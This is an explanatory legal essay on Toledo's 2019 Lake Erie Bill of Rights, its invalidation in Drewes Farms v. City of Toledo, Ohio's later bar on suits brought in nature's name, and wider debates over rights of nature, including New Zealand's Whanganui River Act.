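# The Lake Erie Bill of Rights, its 2020 invalidation, and what it shows about rights for nonhumans and AI

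## The Toledo water crisis and the law that gave Lake Erie rights

The Lake Erie Bill of Rights (LEBOR) was an amendment to the city charter of Toledo, Ohio, that gave Lake Erie and its watershed legal rights. Toledo's voters approved it on February 26, 2019. A farm business sued the next day, and in February 2020 a federal judge struck down the whole amendment in *Drewes Farms Partnership v. City of Toledo*. LEBOR belongs to the rights-of-nature movement, whose supporters want the law to treat ecosystems, rivers or species as holders of rights and not only as property. The case has become a test of how far legal rights can extend beyond humans, and some writers have applied it to artificial intelligence.

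### The crisis and its cause

Toledo takes its drinking water from the western end of Lake Erie. On Saturday, August 2, 2014, the city's water system told customers not to drink from the tap. Operators had found high levels of microcystin, a toxin that can harm the liver and nervous system, in the treated water. The warning lasted until Monday evening. The Toledo law professor Kenneth Kilbert (2020) writes in *Lake Erie Bill of Rights* that nearly half a million people had no safe tap water for those three days.

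Microcystin comes from cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, which have bloomed on the lake almost every summer or fall since about 2000. They thrive on phosphorus. Fifty years ago, most of the lake's phosphorus came from human sewage. The federal Clean Water Act of 1972 required permits for "point sources", such as sewage plant outflows, and municipal plants now contribute less than 10 percent of the phosphorus. Most of it now comes from manure and fertilizer that rain washes off Ohio farmland. The Act treats this runoff as a nonpoint source, which needs no federal permit, and leaves its control largely to the states.

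Ohio relied mainly on paying and persuading farmers to change their practices, though after the crisis the legislature restricted when farmers near the western basin could spread manure and fertilizer. According to Kilbert, experts generally agreed that phosphorus had to fall by about 40 percent, and in 2018 the state's own environmental agency conceded that the mostly voluntary measures were not achieving enough. That July, Governor John Kasich signed an order to declare several watersheds "distressed", a status that permits binding rules on farms. *Rights of Nature and the Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (Sheryl Cunningham, 2025) reports that the order never took effect because officials and other parties disagreed over the criteria.

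### Who wrote the law, and where the idea came from

Residents angry at this record had formed Toledoans for Safe Water. They asked the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), a national advocacy organization, to help draft a bill of rights for the lake, as CELDF's Ohio organizer Tish O'Dell (2018) wrote in *Voting rights and Lake Erie disregarded as justices dispute technicalities*. CELDF had already helped Tamaqua, a Pennsylvania borough, recognize rights of nature in a 2006 ban on dumping sewage sludge. The local group collected the signatures and ran the campaign.

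CELDF wanted to do more than control algae. Its associate director, Mari Margil, told The Christian Science Monitor for *Can a lake have rights?* (2019) that better regulation would not be enough and that the legal system needed a fundamental shift. The newspaper also reported that some advocates, whom it did not name, privately doubted the law would survive in court and saw it as part of a long-term strategy.

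The theory behind the strategy dates to 1972, when Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed giving legal rights to natural objects and to the environment as a whole in *Should Trees Have Standing?* Stone pointed out that the law had once denied rights to children, married women and enslaved people, and that each extension had seemed unthinkable beforehand. Nonhuman entities such as corporations, trusts and cities also already had rights. A ship could even be held liable for an offense. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the condemnation of a vessel involved in piracy, although its owners had known nothing about the piracy.

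Such an entity is called a legal person, which means anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. A legal person need not be conscious, since corporations qualify.

According to Stone, a holder of rights needs a public authority willing to review actions that threaten it. It must also be able to sue on its own behalf, courts must count its own injury, and any remedy must benefit it. Under the common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions, a polluted stream met none of these last three conditions. Only a landowner downstream could sue. The court weighed the landowner's losses against the polluter's costs and ignored the harm to the fish, and the landowner kept the damages.

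Stone gave an example of why this matters. Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, but the landowners who sue have lost only $3,000. If cleaning up would cost the factory more than $3,000, it saves money by paying them and continuing to pollute. A claim for the stream's own losses would raise what the factory owes to $10,000, and the money from that claim would go toward restocking fish, dredging and removing impurities.

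A stream cannot instruct a lawyer, so Stone proposed giving natural objects guardians. A guardian is a person or body that acts in law for a right-holder unable to act for itself, and courts already appointed them for adults who could no longer manage their affairs. Under Stone's plan, anyone who thought a natural object was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian for it. The plan would not ban cutting down trees or give forests the same rights as human beings. In a footnote, Stone suggested that readers might extend the analysis to other things without rights, including computers.

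"Standing" in Stone's title means being entitled to bring a particular lawsuit. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued to stop federal officials from approving a $35 million Disney ski resort in Mineral King Valley, California. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled, four to three, that the club lacked standing. The Court accepted that harm to scenery or ecology could count as an injury, but whoever sued had to be among the injured, and the club had not claimed that its members used the valley.

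Justice William O. Douglas dissented, citing Stone. He proposed a federal rule that would let people bring environmental cases in the name of the threatened place. He thought *Mineral King v. Morton* would be a better title for the suit. People who hiked, fished or camped in the valley would be its legitimate spokesmen. Because a dissent is not binding law, the majority's rule stood.

### The fight to reach the ballot

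Ohio's constitution requires a city's legislative body to put a charter amendment to the voters if 10 percent of the electors sign a petition for it. Toledoans for Safe Water gathered more than 10,000 signatures, and three petitioners filed them on August 6, 2018, in time for the November election. The Lucas County Board of Elections found enough valid signatures but voted 4–0 on August 28 to keep LEBOR off the ballot. The board's lawyer had advised that a city could not create a new kind of lawsuit or give a state court the jurisdiction to hear it.

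The petitioners asked the Ohio Supreme Court to order the board to act. On September 21, 2018, the court refused in *State ex rel. Twitchell v. Saferin*. Six of the seven justices agreed on the result but split evenly on the reason. Three thought the board had reasonably relied on a 2017 precedent that let election boards check whether a proposal was within a city's powers. The other three thought that line of cases was wrong and that the board had no authority to judge the content of a charter amendment. They ruled against the petitioners only because Toledo's city council had not passed an ordinance placing the amendment on the ballot.

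Two weeks later, a majority of the court adopted this second view in a dispute over a different Toledo petition, which sought to keep the county jail downtown. The court ruled 4–3 that the council had to pass an ordinance, although city officials had believed the council's clerk could submit the measure. The next day, the court turned down the LEBOR petitioners again, as Lauren Lindstrom (2018) reported in *Ohio Supreme Court again rules against Lake Erie bill of rights supporters*.

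LEBOR stayed off the November ballot, but the jail ruling had made clear that a later attempt would need a council ordinance. The council passed one on December 4, for a special election in February. An opponent, Josh Abernathy, protested to the elections board that LEBOR exceeded the city's authority and that *Twitchell* had already settled the matter. Two board members said they believed the measure was "on its face unconstitutional and unenforceable", but they voted to put it on the ballot because they thought the jail ruling required them to.

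Abernathy then went to the Ohio Supreme Court, with support from the Ohio Farm Bureau Federation and four other farm groups. The court rejected the challenge on January 23, 2019, in *State ex rel. Abernathy v. Lucas County Board of Elections*, holding that once the council had acted, the board's only job was to put the measure on the ballot. Neither *Twitchell* nor *Abernathy* settled whether LEBOR was lawful. Ellen Essman, of Ohio State University's agricultural law program, noted before the vote that courts could still find it unconstitutional or beyond the city's power.

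Opponents of LEBOR reported $313,205 in campaign money and supporters reported $7,762, according to Great Lakes Now's *Finding the Funds* (2019). The oil company BP provided $302,000 of the opponents' total in a single transfer two weeks before the election. BP said that LEBOR undercut existing environmental law and would expose businesses to lawsuits even when they complied with their permits.

LEBOR won by 9,867 votes to 6,211, or about 61 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Toledo gives Lake Erie legal rights according to its city charter* (2019). The federal court later gave a slightly higher total of 16,215 votes. Kilbert takes the margin as a clear message from a city tired of waiting for its state government. But turnout was only 8.9 percent, so roughly one registered voter in eighteen voted yes. The ballot question, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Toledo, Ohio, Question 2, "Lake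 Erie Bill of Rights" Initiative (February 2019)*, was only whether to add a section titled "Lake Erie Bill of Rights" to the charter.

### What the amendment provided

The City of Toledo's *Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2019) became sections 253 to 260 of the city charter. Its preamble describes the lake's condition as an emergency. It calls for a move from voluntary policies, and from laws that "merely regulate the amount of harm", to outright prohibitions.

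Section 254 contains three rights. Lake Erie and its watershed "possess the right to exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". The people of Toledo have a right to "a clean and healthy environment", which includes a clean and healthy lake, and a right to local self-government. The drafters did not define flourishing, cleanliness or health, but they defined the "Lake Erie Ecosystem" broadly, to include the water features, soil and communities of organisms of the entire watershed, most of which lies outside Toledo. All the rights were "self-executing", meaning that people could enforce them without further legislation.

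Two of the organizers, Markie Miller and Crystal Jankowski, denied that the law made the lake a person. According to Cunningham, they distinguished the rights of an ecosystem from human rights and feared that corporations would exploit "personhood" for nature. They objected to giving the lake the same set of rights as a human being. Lawyers use "person" in a less demanding sense, in which an entity that holds rights and can sue over them is a legal person even if its supporters reject the term.

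The prohibitions in section 255 bound governments and corporations. "Corporation" covered any business entity, including a family farm run as a partnership. An offender faced "the maximum fine allowable under State law for that violation", and each day counted as a separate violation. The city or any resident could also sue in the county's Court of Common Pleas and recover the costs of the case, including attorney fees. Liability for violating the ecosystem's rights was strict, so a polluter would have to pay for the harm even if it had taken all reasonable care. This applied to activities "in or from any jurisdiction", and so to farms far upstream.

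Section 256(d) allowed the city or one or more residents to sue in the name of the Lake Erie Ecosystem as "the real party in interest", the legal term for the party whose right is at stake. Damages would equal the cost of restoring the ecosystem at least to its condition just before the harmful acts began. The money would go to the city, which could spend it only on that restoration.

On paper, this meets all three of Stone's tests. The lake could sue, the court would measure the lake's own injury, and the award would pay for its repair. But LEBOR did not include the guardian Stone proposed. Any Toledo resident could speak for the lake without court appointment or vetting, and without showing any particular knowledge of it or connection to it. The law also had no procedure for resolving disagreements among residents about what the lake needed. Because the prohibitions applied to governments,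 the city could in principle be sued for damages that would go to the city itself.

The remaining provisions set LEBOR above other law. State and federal permits that would violate the amendment were invalid in Toledo, whatever their date, and Ohio's laws and regulations applied in the city only where they were consistent with it. Corporations that violated LEBOR lost their status as "persons" to the extent that it interfered with the new rights, and they could not argue preemption, the rule that state or federal law overrides a conflicting law made at a lower level. Kilbert explains that a company that discharged pollutants as its Clean Water Act permit allowed could not have used the permit as a defense. The drafters evidently expected a legal challenge, because they added a clause to keep the rest of the amendment in force if a court struck down any part of it.

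## Why the court struck the law down, and what it left undecided

Drewes Farms Partnership grows crops in four counties near Toledo. The day after the vote, it filed a complaint stating that it could not survive without fertilizer and that even the best practices could not guarantee keeping all of it out of the lake. In Kilbert's summary, the farm feared potentially massive liability under LEBOR. It claimed that LEBOR violated its First Amendment, equal protection and due process rights, and that Toledo had taken over powers belonging to Ohio and the federal government.

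Three weeks after the vote, with both sides' agreement, Judge Jack Zouhary issued a preliminary injunction that stopped enforcement of LEBOR until the case ended.

### Who could take part in the case

The State of Ohio asked to join the lawsuit on the farm's side. Toledoans for Safe Water asked to join on the city's side, for itself and on behalf of the Lake Erie Ecosystem. The city opposed neither request. Bachelor (2019), in *Case Watch*, explains that Zouhary let the State in because it raised the same question as the farm, whether Ohio law overrode LEBOR. On May 7, 2019, the judge denied the group's request on behalf of both itself and the ecosystem.

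In *Order Denying Motion to Intervene*, Zouhary (2019) called the lake's request "meritless". The only source in US law that the motion cited for the lake's capacity to take part was LEBOR, which let the ecosystem sue only in the Lucas County Court of Common Pleas, a state court. Zouhary acknowledged that some people want natural objects to have standing, and cited Justice Douglas's dissent in *Sierra Club v. Morton*. But he wrote that a district court must follow Congress and higher courts, and so was "not the appropriate body to take that leap". The lake and the group appealed, and Essman (2019) reported in *Case watch* that the Sixth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, left both out of the case.

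Toledoans for Safe Water failed instead because it lacked a substantial legal interest of its own, which it needed to join the case by right. Drafting and campaigning for the law did not give it one, and every Toledo resident shared its members' right to sue polluters. Businesses can often meet this test more easily. In March 2026 the same appeals court held that farm industry groups met all the criteria for joining a Clean Water Act case between Lucas County's commissioners and the federal Environmental Protection Agency, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Lucas Cnty. Bd. of Comm'rs v. United States Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2026).

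The judge could still have admitted the group at his discretion. He declined because it planned to argue for rights of nature, which he said US law did not recognize, and he preferred to spend the time on arguments more likely to settle the case. The group could only file a brief as an outsider. This probably helps explain why the final opinion does not discuss whether nature can hold rights.

### Why the farm and the State had standing

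The city argued that neither the farm nor the State had standing to challenge LEBOR. Zouhary (2020), in *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights*, rejected this argument. He wrote that the likely target of a law need not wait to be prosecuted before challenging it. Drewes Farms spread fertilizer in the watershed, which arguably infringed the lake's rights, and any Toledo resident could sue over it. The State had already suffered an injury, "at least on paper", because LEBOR made conflicting state laws and permits invalid in Toledo. Both injuries came from the city's charter, and a ruling against LEBOR would remove them.

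Hall and Essman (2020) point out in *Case watch* that the city had shown no intention of enforcing LEBOR. This did not help the city's defense, because the law let any resident enforce it without waiting for officials. This power of enforcement also made the threat to the farm real enough for a federal court to hear the case.

### Why the three rights were too vague

The farm and the State had asked for judgment on the pleadings, which a court can grant when the parties do not dispute any material facts. Zouhary therefore decided the case without a trial, based on LEBOR's wording.

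The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees due process of law, which courts have long held requires clear laws. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people must guess at what it forbids. Zouhary explained that an unclear law can trap people who mean to obey it and lets prosecutors, judges and juries enforce it arbitrarily. He added that clarity ensures the government uses its power to carry out a definite choice among competing social values. Courts apply the rule more strictly to laws that impose criminal penalties or strict liability. LEBOR imposed both, but Zouhary concluded that its environmental rights would fail even the least strict version of the test.

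He compared LEBOR with three local laws that federal courts had struck down:

- Cincinnati made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), Justice Potter Stewart delivered the US Supreme Court's opinion against the ordinance. Conduct that annoys one person may not annoy another.
- A township near Detroit regulated machines that keep winter ice away from boats and docks, and limited the ice-free area to a "reasonable radius". The Sixth Circuit's *Belle Maer Harbor v. Charter Township of Harrison* (1999) held this void, partly because the ordinance did not define "reasonable".
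- Columbus banned 46 specific guns, along with other models by the same makers that had "slight modifications or enhancements". In *Springfield Armory v. City of Columbus* (1994), the Sixth Circuit saw no reasoned way to decide which changes were slight.

Zouhary thought LEBOR was even less clear than these laws. The gun and ice cases support him well. A gun owner in Columbus could at least look up the 46 listed models, and a marina owner knew that the rule concerned ice around docks. Those laws were unclear in borderline cases, whereas LEBOR did not name any activity that was clearly forbidden or clearly allowed. *Coates* is a looser match, because the Supreme Court also relied on the right of free assembly. The Court also noted that Ohio's highest court had not narrowed the ordinance by interpretation, and no Ohio court had interpreted LEBOR at all when Zouhary ruled.

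The opinion's main example is fertilizer. Suppose a farmer upstream of Toledo spreads a small amount on a wheat field, and rain washes some of the phosphorus into the lake. If any added phosphorus infringes the lake's right to "flourish", nearly every farm in the watershed is breaking the law. If only a harmful amount does, the farmer needs to know what that amount is, and whether a court would consider this field alone, which may make no measurable difference to a bloom, or the combined runoff from all the farms that cause it. LEBOR contained no number or test to settle this, and it appointed no official who could answer in advance. Liability was also strict, so even a careful farmer could be liable.

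Zouhary thought that catching fish, dredging a riverbed, pulling up weeds, driving a gas-fueled vehicle and removing invasive species might also break the law. Removing invasive species might help native fish to flourish, but it could also interfere with the lake's right to "naturally evolve".

The right of Toledo's people to a "clean and healthy environment" failed for the same reason. Zouhary wrote that the line between clean and unclean "depends on who you ask". He blamed the drafters for avoiding hard choices about how to balance environmental protection against economic activity.

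Constitutions often use broad phrases too. Ohio's grants cities "all powers of local self-government", and LEBOR's third right, to local self-government, used nearly the same words. Zouhary distinguished LEBOR because, unlike the Ohio Constitution, it fined any business or government that violated the right. LEBOR left the amount to state law, but Ohio has no fine for violating a right to self-government. The right also included a system of government that protects "human, civil, and collective rights", and the drafters had not specified what those were. This reasoning suggests that broad language is less of a problem in a law that grants powers or states goals than in one that punishes people.

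### Why nothing survived

LEBOR's severability clause did not keep the rest of the law in force. Under Ohio law, such a clause works only if the remaining parts can stand alone. Zouhary held that they could not, because the prohibitions, fines and lawsuits all depended on the three rights. When the city asked him to leave at least the preamble in place, he replied that it merely declared values and findings, so it contained nothing to invalidate.

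He also ruled that LEBOR exceeded Toledo's power, a second ground that would have defeated much of it even if its wording had been precise. Home rule gives Ohio cities power over their own internal affairs. "Lake Erie is not a pond in Toledo," Zouhary wrote. It borders dozens of cities, four states and two countries, so its health is not one city's internal affair. City laws to protect the lake are generally void if they conflict with Ohio law, and LEBOR declared conflicting Ohio law invalid. The judge called this "a textbook example of what municipal government cannot do." He also cited a 2015 ruling in which a federal court in Pennsylvania struck down part of a similar ordinance in Grant Township because it conflicted with state law.

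The Ohio Attorney General's *Federal Judge Invalidates Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020) quoted the decision's passage about the pond at length. It also included Attorney General Dave Yost's comment, "Let's save Lake Erie – but do it legally."

### The Madison comparison

Zouhary thought Toledo could probably pass a valid law against water pollution if it drafted one carefully. His example was a 2004 ordinance in Madison, Wisconsin, that restricted fertilizers containing phosphorus. He wrote that it had survived "a lawsuit like this one".

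The Madison case was narrower than this suggests. Madison and the surrounding county had banned the sale or use of fertilizers with more than trace amounts of phosphorus. In *Croplife America, Inc. v. City of Madison* (Posner, 2005), makers of "weed and feed" lawn products, which combine a weedkiller with a fertilizer, challenged the ban. They argued that a Wisconsin statute barring local governments from regulating pesticides, including weedkillers, protected their products. Judge Richard Posner, of a different federal appeals court, disagreed. The products counted as both pesticides and fertilizers under Wisconsin law, so the state could regulate the weedkiller and local governments could regulate the phosphorus. The companies had already reformulated their products and were selling them in the county.

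Although vagueness was not an issue in that appeal, the comparison still makes sense on this point, because a gardener can check whether a bag of fertilizer contains phosphorus but cannot look up whether using it lets a lake flourish. The outcome on city power depended on Wisconsin's statutes, which left fertilizer regulation to local governments. Zouhary did not examine whether Ohio's statutes give cities the same power.

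Even a valid Toledo ordinance modeled on Madison's would have done little for Lake Erie, because it would have applied only within Toledo's limits. Most of the phosphorus comes from farmland outside the city, which Toledo had no authority to govern.

### What the court did not decide

Zouhary did not decide whether a lake can have legal rights, so his ruling neither rejects such rights nor supports their advocates. Kilbert notes in a footnote that the court did not invalidate LEBOR for providing that Lake Erie has enforceable rights. Both of the judge's grounds would apply equally to a law that gave nature no rights. For example, a city ordinance that fined companies for failing to keep the environment "healthy" and canceled conflicting state permits would have the same two defects.

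The judge also did not rule on the farm's First Amendment and equal protection claims, or on whether Toledo could strip corporations of legal powers. Hall and Essman were surprised that he examined only one of the many constitutional arguments against LEBOR in any detail. Kilbert thinks LEBOR was also invalid for a reason the judge did not rely on, which is that a city cannot override permits issued under federal law.

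No higher court reviewed the decision. Toledo appealed on March 27, 2020, and withdrew the appeal on May 5, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan Public's *Lake Erie Bill of Rights appeal dropped* (2020) quotes the city's law director, Dale Emch, who said the city had defended the amendment aggressively but would not pursue such complicated legal matters "during this time of budgetary constraints". The Toledo Blade (2020) reported that the city had withdrawn "with little explanation".

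### *Ferner v. State*

In a separate case that has caused some confusion, three Toledo residents, Mike Ferner, Bryan Twitchell and John Michael Durback, sued the State of Ohio in the Lucas County Court of Common Pleas on June 27, 2019. Acting without a lawyer, they asked the court to declare LEBOR valid and forbid anyone from interfering with their rights under it. The court dismissed the complaint in January 2020, six weeks before the federal ruling, because it thought they were only seeking an advisory opinion.

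An Ohio appeals court reversed that dismissal on September 30, 2020. Zmuda (2020), in *Ferner v. State*, called the question "a narrow, procedural issue". When a defendant asks an Ohio court to throw out a complaint at the start, the court must assume that the facts in it are true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. The residents met that standard by describing a real dispute over whether an enacted law was enforceable. The State argued that the federal ruling had made the case pointless. Judge Gene Zmuda replied that federal trial court decisions can persuade Ohio courts but do not bind them. He also wrote that the federal findings placed the merits of the complaint "in doubt", and the residents themselves had conceded that the federal ruling had probably "killed LEBOR".

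*Ferner* did not reverse the federal ruling or reinstate LEBOR, although some accounts say it did. An Ohio court has no power to overturn a federal judgment. The courts' similar names may add to the confusion, because Ohio's Sixth District Court of Appeals decided *Ferner*, while Toledo had taken its federal appeal to the Sixth Circuit. The headline of the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund's *Court Breathes New Life into Lake Erie Bill of Rights Legal Fight* (2020) is also misleading, although the text correctly describes the reversal of a trial court's order. The press release also overstates the opinion by claiming that the court suggested the State might be failing in its obligations to the lake. Zmuda wrote only that the State's argument on standing "appears opposite" to its position in the federal case.

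The case then returned to the county court, where the State asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that LEBOR exceeded the city's powers and created ambiguous crimes. In a brief filed on May 27, probably in 2021, the residents asked the court to stop the State from permitting new large livestock operations until it set an enforceable limit on phosphorus. Press Publications, a local news outlet, reported this brief and the State's reply, the last traceable steps in the case.

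### Ohio's bar on suits by nature

The Ohio legislature had acted against LEBOR before Zouhary ruled. On July 18, 2019, Governor Mike DeWine signed a state budget whose 2,600 pages included a short provision on lawsuits by nature. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association took credit for helping to secure it. Ferner later told the appeals court that a lobbyist for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce had requested it at the last minute, according to Press Publications' *Appeals court hears lake rights case*. The same budget created H2Ohio, a fund for water quality projects, including some to reduce farm runoff.

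The provision, section 2305.011 of the Ohio Revised Code (*Standing of nature or ecosystem*), denies nature and any ecosystem standing to bring or take part in a case in a court of common pleas, the type of county court that LEBOR had designated. It also bars anyone from bringing such a case on nature's behalf or intervening for nature in someone else's, and it forbids suits in these courts against a person who is acting on behalf of nature. State agencies can still enforce environmental laws.

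This is a more categorical limit than the federal ruling. If Toledo gave rights to a pond entirely inside the city and set a precise limit on the phosphorus that anyone could put into it, the law could meet Zouhary's objection to vagueness, and it would be much easier to defend as a matter of the city's internal affairs. But a resident still could not sue in the pond's name in a court of common pleas. In May 2019 Zouhary had said that LEBOR allowed the lake to sue only in the county court, and ten weeks later the legislature barred it from suing there.

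The provision restricts only who may sue in courts of common pleas, though Ferner described it as prohibiting cities from passing laws like LEBOR. It contains no rule about federal courts, and people can still sue over their own injuries. Kilbert found it hard to fault the judge for striking down LEBOR, but considered the statute an overreaction to a single flawed law.

Zouhary did not rely on the Ohio statute, which surprised Hall and Essman. His ruling and the statute are therefore separate obstacles, and repealing the statute would not revive LEBOR. The statute took effect on October 17, 2019, and was still in the Ohio Revised Code in 2025.

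## What the defeat shows about rights for nature

Judge Zouhary did not decide whether a lake can have rights, so both supporters and opponents of the idea have found support for their views in LEBOR's defeat. Some critics think the vagueness for which the law was struck down is a flaw in rights of nature generally. Kilbert and others accept the idea and blame LEBOR's drafting and the choice to enact it through a city charter. CELDF, which helped write LEBOR, blames a legal system that it says protects polluters from voters.

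### The case that the idea is flawed

A right normally protects an interest, and it is doubtful that an ecosystem has definite interests. A bloom of cyanobacteria harms people who drink the water, but it is good for the cyanobacteria, which arguably belong to the "communities of organisms" that LEBOR counted as part of the lake's ecosystem. To call the bloom an injury to the lake, a person has to decide which condition of the lake counts as flourishing. A resident who sued in the lake's name would be asking a court to enforce the resident's own idea of a good lake, and if that is right, better wording would not have helped.

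*Applying the Rights of Nature to the Rights of Animals*, by the law student Liddell, summarizes related criticisms from several scholars. Noah Sachs argues that "nature" does not clearly identify what receives the rights, and that the rights are often "vague and incoherent". Julien Bétaille adds that unclear rights are hard to enforce. Both also worry that a law detailed and strong enough to enforce might restrict human activity more than the public will accept.

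Supporters often reply by pointing to corporations. Kilbert asks why a real entity should not benefit from rights when a fictional one does. But a corporation's directors and shareholders have legal authority to decide its goals, and nobody has that authority for a lake until a law appoints someone.

It is also unclear what such rights would achieve. Kilbert lists three possible advantages. The lake's own injury might be enough for standing, without an injured person having to come forward. Courts might give more weight to protecting the lake than the Clean Water Act does, since the Act allows pollution under permits. And advocates might be more persuasive if they spoke for the lake and not only for themselves. Kilbert concedes that the legal advantages are not yet clear. *Nature's Personhood and Property's Virtues*, a paper by Laura Spitz and Eduardo Peñalver that Kilbert cites, identifies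 all three advantages but questions the value of the first two. If those doubts are justified, the main benefit of such rights is to make advocacy more persuasive.

### The case that only this law was flawed

Kilbert thinks a clearer, more limited law might have a legitimate place in Ohio, and sketches one in a footnote. Toledo could let any resident sue in Lake Erie's name to stop a farm inside the city from operating if it doesn't follow an approved nutrient management plan, which governs its use of manure and fertilizer. Kilbert compares this to a Pittsburgh ordinance that bans new natural gas extraction in the city and lets residents enforce the ban in the name of local ecosystems.

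This model would largely meet Zouhary's objections, because a farmer can check whether a plan has been approved and the rule would apply only within the city. But the plan would determine what the farmer may do, and the lake's right to flourish would have no separate role. Like an ordinance on Madison's model, it would leave most of the phosphorus unregulated, and Ohio's 2019 bar on suits by nature would prevent residents from enforcing it in the lake's name in the county courts.

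Gallentine, then a law student, argued in *Should Lakes Have Standing?* (2025) that LEBOR's drafters were right to seek rights for the lake but wrong to seek them from a city. Gallentine faulted CELDF for repeatedly using the same formula, in which local governments adopt broad rights they lack the power to grant. Grant Township, Pennsylvania, for example, put similar rights into a home rule charter after a federal court ruled against its ordinance. In 2020 the state's environmental agency cited the charter when it revoked the permit for a well that would take fracking waste. The operator later found a leak and plugged the well, but the charter also turned out to be unconstitutional.

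Gallentine wants Congress to give rights to all the Great Lakes. Courts would appoint guardians, who could inspect the lakes and sue polluters. Any damages would go into a trust for restoration, whereas Clean Water Act penalties go to the US Treasury. Congress can regulate interstate commerce and override state law, and the federal government can negotiate with Canada, so this plan would avoid the limits on a city's power. Gallentine acknowledges that a federal law would be hard to pass, which is why another writer, Desmond Nichols, prefers amending state constitutions.

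A federal version of the law could still be struck down for vagueness, because the Constitution requires due process from the federal government too. Gallentine wants rights broad enough to cover threats nobody has identified yet, without a list of forbidden substances. Rights that broad would face the same objection that defeated LEBOR.

### The case against the legal system

CELDF objects that environmental law regulates harm instead of prohibiting it. In *The Great Lakes Want Their Rights Back*, CELDF (2026) republished an article by Tamara Graham, which argues that permits make pollution legal up to a threshold and that companies usually pay only small fines for exceeding it. Even a perfectly enforced permit system would therefore allow damage. CELDF's earlier account of its work, *Truth, Reckoning & Right Relationship*, describes the system as "set up to protect corporations" rather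 than broken.

The events in Toledo fit this account. Opponents of LEBOR outspent its supporters by about forty to one and still lost the vote. The farm had standing to sue the next day, but the judge refused to let the lake take part in the case. Within five months, the legislature had also closed the county courts to the lake.

CELDF's *Judge Refuses to Acknowledge Lake Erie's Rights* (2020), a press release from the day after the ruling, accused Zouhary of silencing "the voices of the people and nature". CELDF's Tish O'Dell said he could have begun to interpret the ideas Toledo's people had put forward. CELDF also found it ironic that, in explaining how LEBOR would injure the farm and the State, the judge had described how both would violate the lake's rights.

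This is more convincing about the politics than about the ruling. The rule against vague laws also protects people with little power. In *Coates*, which Zouhary cited, it protected people whom Cincinnati could have prosecuted for being annoying on a sidewalk. A federal judge also generally cannot save a city law by reading it more narrowly than the state's courts have.

The appeal to democracy is also less simple than CELDF suggests, because Ohio's legislature is elected too, and Toledo's voters would have imposed strict liability on farmers in other counties and states, who had no vote in the city. CELDF has a better case against the legislature's conduct, since the legislature didn't control farm runoff effectively and didn't let Toledo's residents try. Kilbert calls it "perhaps the most blameworthy" of the three branches of government.

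### Whether a right to flourish can be definite

LEBOR's measure of damages, the cost of restoration, was fairly definite. But it applied only after a court had found a violation, and the law had no similarly definite test for what counted as a violation.

A legislature could supply the test by defining flourishing partly by the 40 percent cut in phosphorus that experts recommend, then dividing the permitted amount among farms. Each farmer would know the limit. But those limits would then determine most of what the law required, as the plan does in Kilbert's model, and a critic could fairly ask why the law needed to mention rights at all. One answer is that the right would give people grounds to challenge a limit that proved too weak. A court hearing such a challenge would still have to decide how healthy the lake ought to be.

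In the article CELDF republished, O'Dell says that rights of nature belong to ecosystems as living communities, not to each deer, tree or fish. That distinction would resolve Zouhary's worry about catching a single fish, though it was not clear in LEBOR. It would not help a farmer whose fertilizer contributes slightly to a bloom that affects the whole lake.

Courts have applied broad environmental rights in cases against governments. Ecuador's 2008 constitution protects nature's right to exist, and in 2011 a court there enforced it against a local government for the first time. According to Liddell, the plaintiffs sued on behalf of the Vilcabamba River and stopped a construction project that had dumped excavated material into it without a permit. In *Held v. State* (2024), the Montana Supreme Court applied people's right to a "clean and healthful environment" under the state constitution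 and ruled against state laws that barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews.

Neither case required a private business to guess what it could do without being fined. Both suggest that a broad right can limit government even when it would be too vague to support a penalty.

Even then, courts may interpret the right so narrowly that it protects very little. In 1971, Pennsylvania's voters approved a constitutional right to clean air and pure water by about three to one. Two years later, a state court adopted a test that required officials to follow existing environmental laws, make a reasonable effort to limit the damage, and avoid harm that clearly outweighed the benefits. Gallentine sees this as evidence that such a right is powerless without detailed legislation. The same criticism applies to an undefined right for the Great Lakes.

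### Who speaks for an ecosystem

People who care about nature can disagree about what it needs. Liddell gives the example of the northern spotted owl, an endangered bird that the invasive barred owl is displacing. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has killed thousands of barred owls to save the spotted owl. Someone concerned with the ecosystem may support the killing, while someone concerned with individual animals may oppose it. If both could sue in the forest's name, a court would need some way to choose between them.

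Justice Douglas's dissent in *Sierra Club v. Morton* would have let both a zoologist and a logger speak for a river, and LEBOR would have let any Toledo resident speak for the lake, but neither designated a specific representative.

Appointing a guardian settles who has authority, but not what the guardian should seek for the lake. A court can replace a guardian who does the job badly. A guardian for an adult who has lost mental capacity can often consult the person's earlier wishes. An ecosystem has never had wishes, so its guardian has to rely on science and on values that a legislature or community has chosen.

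New Zealand has accepted this and settled the choice of guardians by political agreement. In 2014 it made Te Urewera, a former national park, a legal person. Gallentine notes that a board exercises Te Urewera's rights, and that the Tūhoe, the Māori people of the area, choose some of its members and the national government chooses the others.

### What New Zealand did for the Whanganui River

The closest successful counterpart to LEBOR is New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act of 2017. Whanganui Māori had contested the government's control of the river since the nineteenth century, and the two sides negotiated a settlement that the Act carried out. The Act recognizes the river as a living whole "from the mountains to the sea" and makes it a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua.

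Two people act for the river in an office called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi, or Māori tribes, with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. Officials making decisions under many existing laws must take account of the river's status and of four values set out in the Act. The government transferred the parts of the riverbed it owned to the river and provided a NZ$30 million fund for its health.

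The Act avoids LEBOR's main legal problems. A national parliament passed it, so no higher level of government could override it. It does not fine people for preventing the river from flourishing. Its broad language mostly guides officials, as constitutional language does. Specific people are responsible for explaining what that language means for a proposed project.

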